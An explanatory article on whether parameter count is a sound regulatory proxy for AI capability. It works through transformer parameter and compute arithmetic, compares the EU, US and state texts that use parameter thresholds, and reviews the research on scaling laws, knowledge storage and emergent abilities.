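# Parameter count as a proxy for AI model capability in regulation

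## What is a parameter, and how is a model's size counted?

A parameter is a number inside an AI model that training adjusts. A model's parameter count is how many of these numbers it stores, and developers usually quote it as the model's size. Some lawmakers use the count to help decide which models a rule covers. For example, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital (an explanatory passage) of the EU's AI Act. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to handle a wide range of tasks. The count is appealing because larger models have tended to do more and developers already know the figure, but its usefulness depends on what it includes.

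### From a line to a language model

The simplest case is a straight line, y = wx + b. If the line predicts a flat's monthly rent from its floor area, x is the area, y is the predicted rent, w is the rent for each extra square metre and b is a fixed amount. This model has two parameters, w and b. Training starts with arbitrary values for both, compares the predictions with real rents, and adjusts w and b slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the line fits about as well as a line can. Engineers call w a weight and b a bias. Most parameters in a large model are weights, so people often call all the parameters "the weights". *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning has grown from two-parameter models of roughly this kind to networks with trillions of parameters.

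A language model makes predictions too, but about text. Its unit is the token, a word or piece of a word, and it predicts which token comes next. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer works in stages:

- It looks up each token in a large table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a list of numbers that represents the token.
- It passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words before. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately.
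- After the last layer it compares the final list with every token in its vocabulary and gives each one a probability of coming next.

Depth is the number of layers the model applies one after another. Width is the length of the list that represents each token inside a layer. Engineers choose both before training starts, so neither is a parameter, but together they determine most of the parameter count.

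The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a real text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and these values are averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of about 10.8. A lower loss is better, and zero would mean perfect prediction. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss and shifts every parameter slightly, just as with w and b. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that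 introduced the model.

### Counting a transformer's parameters

The parameter count of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, can be calculated from the model's shape with simple arithmetic. Nearly all the parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies the list of numbers representing a token. A matrix that turns one list of *d* numbers into another of the same length has *d* × *d*, or *d*², entries.

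The attention step has four matrices of this size. Three of them produce what engineers call the query, the key and the value. The query of one token, set against the keys of earlier tokens, determines how much of each earlier token's value flows in. A fourth matrix converts the result back into the layer's ordinary format. That makes 4*d*². The feed-forward step has two larger matrices: one stretches the list to four times its length and the other shrinks it back. Each has 4*d*² entries, so together they add 8*d*². A layer therefore holds about 12*d*² parameters, and the whole stack holds

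parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width².

Kaplan and colleagues give this formula for the standard proportions. It leaves out biases and a few other small terms, which hardly matter because they grow in proportion to the width rather than its square.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its layers contain 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion, parameters. The embedding matrix has 12,288 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which adds 0.62 billion. A smaller table, which marks each token's position in a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, adds 25 million. The total is 174.6 billion. Brown and colleagues give this figure in an appendix and round it to 175 billion elsewhere.

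The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples the count, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Models with very different shapes can therefore have the same count. A model with 36 layers of width 1,536 and one with 9 layers of width 3,072 both have exactly the same number of parameters in their layers, about 1.02 billion, but the first puts each token through four times as many successive steps. Whether the deeper model performs better has to be tested by experiment. The table shows the calculations for these cases, using GPT-3's vocabulary and passage length for the two hypothetical models.

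| Model | Depth | Width | Parameters in layers | Parameters in embeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 40 million | 125 million |
| Deep, narrow example | 36 | 1,536 | 1.02 billion | 80 million | 1.10 billion |
| Shallow, wide example | 9 | 3,072 | 1.02 billion | 161 million | 1.18 billion |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 0.64 billion | 174.6 billion |

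### From parameters to training compute

Parameter count also feeds into the other size measure that regulators use, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip. For a dense transformer the usual estimate is

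training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. It involves two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values that travel between layers. Each takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4. For GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the published estimate.

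The European Commission (2025) recommends the same formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, and its worked examples show that a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another, with only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1.7 times as much.

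The formula is an approximation that leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention step, which grows with the length of the passage. Brown and colleagues put that work at typically under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. According to Kaplan and colleagues, it can be neglected when the model's width is well above one twelfth of the passage length in tokens. GPT-3's width is far above this threshold, which is 171 for its passages of 2,048 tokens. But a model of the same width trained on passages of a million tokens would fall far below the threshold, and the formula would miss most of its compute. The European Commission repeats the condition in a footnote but seems to have garbled it, comparing the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically every language model meets the Commission's version, so providers couldn't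 tell from the footnote when long passages make the formula unreliable.

### Size, capability and risk

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A threshold is the value of a proxy at which legal duties begin, or at which the law presumes that they do. The blood-alcohol limit for drivers is a threshold set on a proxy. Police can measure alcohol at the roadside in a minute, but the impairment that causes crashes is much harder to measure. A parameter threshold works the same way, but it requires two inferences, from size to capability and from capability to risk. People who debate such thresholds often conflate the three.

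A model's size is the number of parameters it stores. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so an untrained model, whose parameters are random and whose output is gibberish, is the same size as the trained one.

Capability is what a model can do, such as translate a contract or find a flaw in software. Most of the evidence connecting capability to size is indirect and relies on loss. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to the number of parameters and training tokens. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) stresses that they typically hold everything else constant, including the architecture and the training data. The models a regulator has to compare come from different developers and years and were trained on different data, so other factors vary along with size.

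*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a register of advanced models. It calls the parameter count a "useful proxy" for overall capability, whereas Gupta and colleagues call model size a "red herring" that people favour because it is easy to obtain. Their positions are closer than these phrases suggest, since McKernon and colleagues would replace or supplement their proxies with capability tests once the tests are good enough, and Gupta and colleagues concede that capability is hard to quantify and that current benchmarks define it poorly. They still disagree about whether a rough measure is better than none in the meantime.

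Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and much of it depends on factors outside the model. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the combination of a model, the data it can access and the purpose for which someone uses it. The same model can also carry quite different risks depending on how its developer releases it. If a model that runs only on its developer's servers turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can shut off access, as McKernon and colleagues point out, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A rule that sets duties by parameter count relies on the assumptions that size tracks capability and that capability tracks risk, and either can fail while the other holds.

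### What goes into the count

Even the number itself involves choices. The oldest disagreement is about embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of model size, because loss then followed the count more cleanly. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which revisited the same questions, counted all parameters, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out. Brown and colleagues did both in one paper: their list of models gives total parameters, while their chart of loss against compute excludes embeddings. (In a couple of places they also call GPT-3 a 200-billion-parameter model, presumably a slip or a generous rounding.)

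Whether embeddings are counted makes little difference for the largest models. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but about a third of GPT-3 Small's, and the share rises with the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens at a width of 1,536 would need 384 million embedding parameters. Some models double that figure by using a separate matrix of the same size to convert the final list of numbers into token probabilities, instead of reusing the embedding matrix.

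Add-on modules raise a similar problem. Models that accept pictures often use a separate network to convert them into lists of numbers, and customers may add a small set of weights to adapt a model to one task. Other systems search a store of documents before they answer. Brown and colleagues mention one whose search index had 15.3 billion parameters, more than the 11-billion-parameter model they list beside it. A parameter rule would have to specify whether such components are part of the model. The European Commission has made some similar decisions for training compute. For example, providers need not count the compute that went into auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. A parameter rule would also have to specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones, meaning those that process a given token, since the two totals differ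 in sparse models.

Reporting rules can also specify how precise the count must be. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. McKernon and colleagues suggest accuracy within 10% for their proposed register. Such tolerances are harmless for a model far from any threshold, but near one they can matter as much as the definition. A model with 34 layers of width 1,536, and GPT-3's vocabulary and passage length, has 963 million parameters without its embeddings and 1.04 billion with them. It would therefore fall below a one-billion threshold on Kaplan's definition and above it on Chinchilla's.

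## Which rules use parameter counts, and for what purpose?

Lawmakers and campaigners have used parameter counts in four ways: to help define a class of models, to give officials one factor to weigh, to require developers to disclose a model's size, and to trigger legal duties for any model above a certain size. A figure of one billion parameters appears in EU, US federal and state texts, but its legal effect ranges from large to almost none. None of the proposals described below that use size as a trigger has become law.

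### Defining a class of models

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The binding definition, in Article 3(63), contains no parameter figure. *Recital 98* gives a figure of a billion parameters, together with a large amount of training data and self-supervision. In self-supervision, the training signal comes from the data itself, without hand-labeled examples, as when a language model predicts the next token.

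This is much weaker than a threshold. Size counts only together with the data and the training method, and the recital presents it as just one possible sign of generality. A model that meets the conditions should count as general, but a model with 800 million parameters may still qualify on other grounds.

Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that they have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. A company with a two-billion-parameter model that only transcribes speech could therefore argue from Article 3(63) that its model isn't general, and the recital wouldn't decide the question. The recital's figure of one billion parameters still matters in practice, because providers need some way to tell whether they have the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the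 European Commission. The Commission's guidelines of the same year help providers tell by converting the billion parameters into a training-compute figure, 10²³ FLOP.

The drafting history doesn't explain the choice of a billion. In a draft of the EU AI Act (2024), which the committee of member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the passage was recital 60b. It had "among other criteria" where the final text has "inter alia", and a couple of verbs took a different form. The figure, the data condition and the self-supervision condition were already there. (So was the phrase "a billion of parameters", which survived the editing.)

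The United States wrote a higher figure into a narrower definition. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions:

- its training data are broad;
- its training relies, as a rule, on self-supervision;
- it has "at least tens of billions of parameters";
- it can be put to use in many different contexts; and
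- it is very good, or would be after easy modification, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons.

A model had to meet every condition, so the parameter count could only exclude models. A five-billion-parameter model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would have been too small to meet the definition. A harmless model with 500 billion parameters would have failed the last condition, which required a dangerous capability.

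The class mattered mostly for the government's own duties. The order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists it as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. For example, the order told the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), especially for dual-use foundation models. Companies' duty to report to the government depended on a separate threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. By the usual formula, a dense model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 quadrillion training tokens to reach that threshold. That is about 46 times the 36 trillion tokens in the Commission's worked example, so the parameter figure can hardly have affected who had to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20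 January 2025.

By then, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, had already adopted the definition for its 2024 report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Glossary* for the report uses "foundation model" as a synonym for the order's longer term, although the agency acknowledges that AI researchers use the words more broadly, without requiring tens of billions of parameters. The government added that minimum to a term that Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021 without one, as Gupta and colleagues show in their comparison of definitions.

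The addition limits the scope of the report's main finding. NTIA concluded that there was not yet enough evidence on the marginal risks of open dual-use foundation models to justify restricting their weights. On a strict reading, that conclusion covers only models with tens of billions of parameters, so citing it in defence of an open model with seven billion goes beyond what NTIA found.

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, write disclosure rules for foundation models. It also sets a minimum size for a foundation model of one billion parameters, the same figure as in the EU recital, although Beyer told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress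 Crafts Framework*, that the sponsors were "trying not to be Europe with the heavy-touch EU AI Act".

In the bill, a foundation model is one that, among other things, "generally contains" at least that many. The adverb is odd. A class of models can generally contain a billion parameters, but a particular model either does or doesn't, and a court would have to decide whether 900 million is enough. The question might seldom come up, because a provider has duties only if its foundation model also meets at least one further test:

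- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads; or
- it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A dense model with under a billion parameters would need to train on at least about 17 quadrillion tokens to reach the last figure. The size condition could therefore exclude only small models that are very popular or potentially dangerous, and there is no obvious reason for a transparency law to leave out the dangerous ones.

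### One factor among several

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings risk-management duties. The Commission may also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In deciding, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They are, in order, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach among business users and the number of registered end-users.

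Being listed first gives the parameter count no special weight. The annex attaches a figure to only one criterion. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex gives no number of parameters that would count for or against designation. Recital 111, which explains the procedure, gives examples of the criteria but leaves out the parameter count. By contrast, it describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

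A provider can't use Annex XIII to work out in advance whether its model is too big, which is a real drawback for a company planning a product. But a poor proxy does less damage here than in a definition. A fixed figure in a definition excludes any model that misses it, whereas an official who has a model's benchmark results can discount its size when the two conflict.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's summary of the proposal lists later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, lighter documentation for smaller companies and more central oversight, but no change to recital 98 or Annex XIII. The Commission evidently did not set out to change how the Act uses parameter counts, though the summary predates the negotiations, and a change could have been added then.

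### Triggering duties and requiring disclosure

The bluntest use of the count came early. State senator Barry Finegold filed the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1827* (2023) on 20 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the resulting *Bill S.31*, in the Massachusetts Legislature, duties would fall on any company operating a model that generated text or other output and had "a capacity of at least one billion parameters". The company would have to watermark its model's text or offer another way to authenticate it, obtain consent before collecting people's data, assess risks regularly and register with the state's attorney general. There was no further test of capability, users or revenue. (The drafters had help from ChatGPT, as the bill's final section discloses.)

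Registration would have included a description of the model's "capacity", which the bill measures in parameters, so companies would apparently have had to disclose the count as well. Providers also state the total in the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, where it isn't tied to a threshold. Disclosure is the least demanding use of the count, because the count doesn't have to separate one model from another. Beyer's federal bill uses a threshold of one billion parameters but doesn't include the count in its required disclosures, which do cover the computing power used to train and run a model. The FTC would have to find out from another source whether a model had reached a billion parameters.

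Three representatives introduced the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 6286* (2023) in April of that year. In the text on LegiPlex, its statement of purpose and definition of a large-scale model match those in the Massachusetts bill almost word for word, including the use of ChatGPT as the example. The fact that both bills use one billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that two groups of legislators thought the figure was right. In May, a committee recommended holding the Rhode Island bill for further study, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2023) lists it as dead.

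The Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* (2025) adapts the federal definition, with nearly the same five conditions as Biden's order but "at least 10 billion parameters" in place of "tens of billions". A model that met these conditions would count as an "inherently dangerous" system. Its developer would have to test it to a federal standard before release, and anyone deploying it would have to file a safety assessment with the state. The bill also classes every generative AI system as inherently dangerous, whatever its size, so a chatbot with eight billion parameters would bring the same duties as one with 80 billion. The parameter threshold could therefore matter only for a dangerous model that generated no content. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill as dead as of 29 May 2026.

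Campaigners have asked for much stronger triggers. PauseAI (2024), a group that wants to halt the training of more powerful AI, proposes an international agency that would have to approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. A stricter rule would apply to general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody could train without a guarantee of safety. A model would fall under this rule if it had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or had capabilities that experts expected to exceed GPT-4's.

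Because PauseAI's stricter rule joins its size and capability tests with "or", a model's parameter count can only bring it under the rule, whereas in Biden's order it could only exclude a model. PauseAI's rule would require a safety guarantee for a trillion-parameter model that had barely trained and produced gibberish, but it would also cover a small, capable model, because the capability test would still apply. Biden's order covered neither. Whether regulating the first model is a worse mistake than missing the second depends on whether a regulator is more worried about needless paperwork or about overlooking a dangerous model.

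| Text | Parameter figure | Use | What else matters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | 1 billion | Helps define a class | Large amount of data, self-supervision | In force, not binding by itself |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | None | One factor among seven | Data, compute, inputs and outputs, benchmarks, reach, users | In force |
| EU *Model Documentation Form* | None; asks for the total | Disclosure | – | Part of the EU's code of practice |
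| Executive Order 14110 | "At least tens of billions" | Helps define a class | Broad data, wide use, dangerous capability | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 | 1 billion, "generally" | Helps define a class | Risk, users, downloads or compute | Introduced March 2026 |
| Massachusetts S.31 | 1 billion | Trigger and disclosure | Generates text or other output | Not enacted |
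| Rhode Island H 6286 | 1 billion | Same definition as S.31 | Generates text or other output | Dead |
| Vermont H.341 | 10 billion | Defines a class with duties | Dangerous capability; all generative systems covered anyway | Dead |
| PauseAI proposal | 1 billion | Trigger for approval | – | Campaign proposal |
| PauseAI proposal | 1 trillion | Trigger for a conditional ban | Compute or capability would also be enough | Campaign proposal |

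### What the texts leave undefined

The order's phrase "at least tens of billions" is hard to apply to a model with 15 billion parameters. Taken literally, the plural implies at least 20 billion, which would exclude the model. Gupta and colleagues read the phrase as more than 10 billion, and Vermont's legislators also chose 10 billion, a threshold that would include it. The order doesn't specify which reading is correct.

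Apart from the *Model Documentation Form*, none of these texts specifies whether to count total or active parameters. Verbs such as "contains" suggest the total, and a court would probably start with that reading. A sparse model that stores 40 billion parameters but uses eight billion for each token would meet the order's size condition only if total parameters are counted. The texts also don't specify whether to count embeddings and add-on modules.

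The order defines "model weight" as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs, but it doesn't define "parameter". Massachusetts tried to define the word as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. That is far too broad because it doesn't require the value to be set by training. It would include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and arguably also the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it reads. In a model with 36 layers of width 1,536, the keys and values for a passage of 2,048 tokens come to 2 × 36 × 1,536 × 2,048, or about 226 million numbers. If these counted as parameters, a model of 900 million parameters could cross the one-billion threshold partway through a long document.

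The conditions that accompany the parameter count are also unclear. Gupta and colleagues point out that policy documents apply only to models trained on a "large" amount of data but don't say how much, which leaves developers room to argue that they are exempt.

Legislators have also made less provision for updating parameter figures than for updating other thresholds in the same texts. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for adjusting the compute threshold as technology changes, and the Commission has the power to do so, but recital 98 has no similar provision for its figure of one billion parameters. Beyer's bill would let the FTC revise the figures for users, downloads and compute, but doesn't list the one billion parameters among the figures it could revise.

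### Rules without a parameter figure

Compute thresholds seem to have been more common than parameter thresholds by 2024, judging by a table in which Gupta and colleagues compare seven papers and policy documents. Six give a figure for training compute and only two, Biden's order and the AI Act, give one for parameters, yet Gupta and colleagues describe parameter thresholds as a common regulatory strategy. The table also makes the documents look more inconsistent than they are, because it lists the EU's figures of one billion parameters and 10²⁵ FLOP side by side as if they applied to the same class of models. The parameter figure helps to identify general-purpose models, while the compute figure identifies the much smaller group presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act.

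More recent laws and bills mostly do not use parameter counts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its thresholds in training compute and company revenue. A federal bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* defines advanced systems by 10²⁶ training operations. Finegold, who had proposed the billion-parameter trigger in Massachusetts, followed it with *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). According to a machine-written summary on BillTrack50, the committee's version applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

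The change is easiest to trace in Vermont, where Representative Priestley was the lead sponsor of both H.341 and its successor, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026). H.792 would make developers liable for harm from "high-impact" systems if they failed to take reasonable care. It keeps H.341's wording about systems that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously risky tasks. But its definition drops the 10-billion-parameter condition and covers such systems "regardless of the number of parameters".

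## Why do larger models tend to be more capable?

There is solid evidence that larger models tend to be more capable. When researchers build several models in the same way but vary the size, the larger ones predict text better, and better prediction usually brings better results on tasks. Two partial explanations are that a larger model can store more information and can keep more patterns separate.

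### Kaplan's size law

The usual starting point is the work of Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit. As a quality filter, each link needed at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of user approval. The collection contained about 23 billion tokens, and a standard training run processed about 131 billion, which is between five and six passes through the collection.

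The loss on text that the models had not seen in training followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076.

This is a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of about 16%. The table shows the loss that the formula predicts and the probability that a model with that loss typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean). The model size in the last row is beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

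| Parameters, without embeddings | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |

Loss falls steadily but slowly as models grow, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. A small fall in loss can still matter a lot, because the loss is an average over every token. In the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", most of the words test a model's grammar, and only the last tests whether it has learned the fact.

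The trend was persuasive because it was regular. It held over six orders of magnitude in model size, and it extended beyond the kind of text the models had trained on. They had trained only on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users liked, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2.

However, the formula holds only when neither data nor training is the bottleneck. If the amount of text stays fixed while the model grows, the loss eventually stops falling and the model starts to overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this, and that a billion-parameter model needs about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the amount they had. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later fitted a formula with separate terms for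 parameters and data, but in both formulas, parameter count predicts loss only if the developer has enough training text.

### Room to store facts

A model can't work out the capital of Burkina Faso from grammar, so it has to store the fact in its parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, plus a workplace determined by the employer.

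Because the facts are chosen at random, the information in them can be counted. A fact with *n* equally likely values carries log₂ *n* bits, so a birth city picked from 200 carries 7.6 bits and a birth date picked from 67,200 carries 16. One person's attributes total about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li turned the biographies into English sentences, trained models of many sizes on them, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

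The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of depths and widths. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of the biographies, and a model twice the size can hold twice as many. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to reach this rate. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per parameter, so a large model trained with few exposures to each fact may store no more than a smaller model trained with more.

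*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the dataset with the model's help than without it, and counted that saving as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the saving rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

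The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in uncertainty about a random string. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had learned from varied English sentences and tied to the right person, and their models also had to learn the sentences themselves. The amount of training differed too. By the published settings, the model with 6.9 million parameters would have been trained on each of those 36,000 sequences more than 50,000 times, though Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training far beyond 1,000 exposures adds much. Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made by quantization (storing each parameter with fewer digits). That seems to be a misreading, because Allen-Zhu and Li used quantization only in a separate test of how much knowledge survived it.

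A third experiment shows how much the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. But in all three experiments, storage grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, which matters more for the proxy than the exact number of bits per parameter.

Estimates of how much real-world knowledge a given number of parameters can hold are much less reliable. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They believe, but did not measure, that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites other researchers' estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise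 every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 training passes. The two estimates assume different sources and training, but the gap of more than a hundredfold is still a good reason to avoid a rule that covers "models that know more than an encyclopedia".

Limited storage may also lead models to learn skills more general than recall. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and then began to generalise.

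### Room to keep patterns apart

The second explanation concerns the list of numbers that represents each token inside a layer. Researchers call a property that a model tracks, such as "this text is in French", a feature, and they think of each feature as a direction in the space that the list describes. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Models track more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this arrangement, known as superposition, as representing more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of the others.

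A wider model has less interference. When many directions share a space as evenly as possible, the typical overlap is about 1/√width, on a scale from 0 for right angles to 1 for identical directions. That is 0.036 at GPT-3 Small's width of 768 and 0.009 at GPT-3's width of 12,288. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it should be proportional to 1/width.

Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) found that loss was inversely proportional to width in a toy model that only had to compress a list of features and recover it. They then checked four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 that the toy model predicts, so doubling the width would cut this part by nearly half.

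The match is encouraging but doesn't prove that interference is the cause. The toy model has no attention or feed-forward steps, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those steps must also add losses, which presumably depend on depth. They also expect interference to matter less above 70 billion parameters, because developers have scaled the largest models more in depth than in width. Interference therefore explains the effect of size better in small and medium models than in the much larger ones covered by some of the thresholds in the previous section.

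### From loss to abilities

Regulators want to know whether a model can do something useful or dangerous, and the relationship between loss and abilities is less regular than the one between size and loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and they needed the full 175 billion to add numbers with four or five digits.

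One of their cases is a good argument for size. GPT-3 had failed at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later managed the task at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture they had proposed. (It also used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, so size can't take all the credit.)

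*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability at particular model sizes can come from how researchers score tests. This matters for regulation because, if the jumps were real, a parameter threshold could be set just below the size at which a dangerous ability appears. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. As the skill improves steadily, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, the improvement with size was gradual, Quanta Magazine reports. They also blamed weak statistics, according to the abstract quoted in *Emergence*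 (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six of their tasks, the loss was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still close to chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right.

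Later evidence supports their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on two sets of exam questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which can change smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

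Neither view gives much support to a fixed parameter threshold. If progress is gradual, there is no natural place to set one. Even if some abilities appear abruptly, the 2024 study ties the change to a level of loss, which a model can reach with fewer parameters if it has better data. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed.

The argument about metrics also matters less for safety than it might seem. A program that breaks into a computer generally has to work from start to finish, so the all-or-nothing score may be the right way to judge danger. But a regulator who watched only that score would get little warning, and would get more from the smoother measure.

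### Comparing sizes within one family

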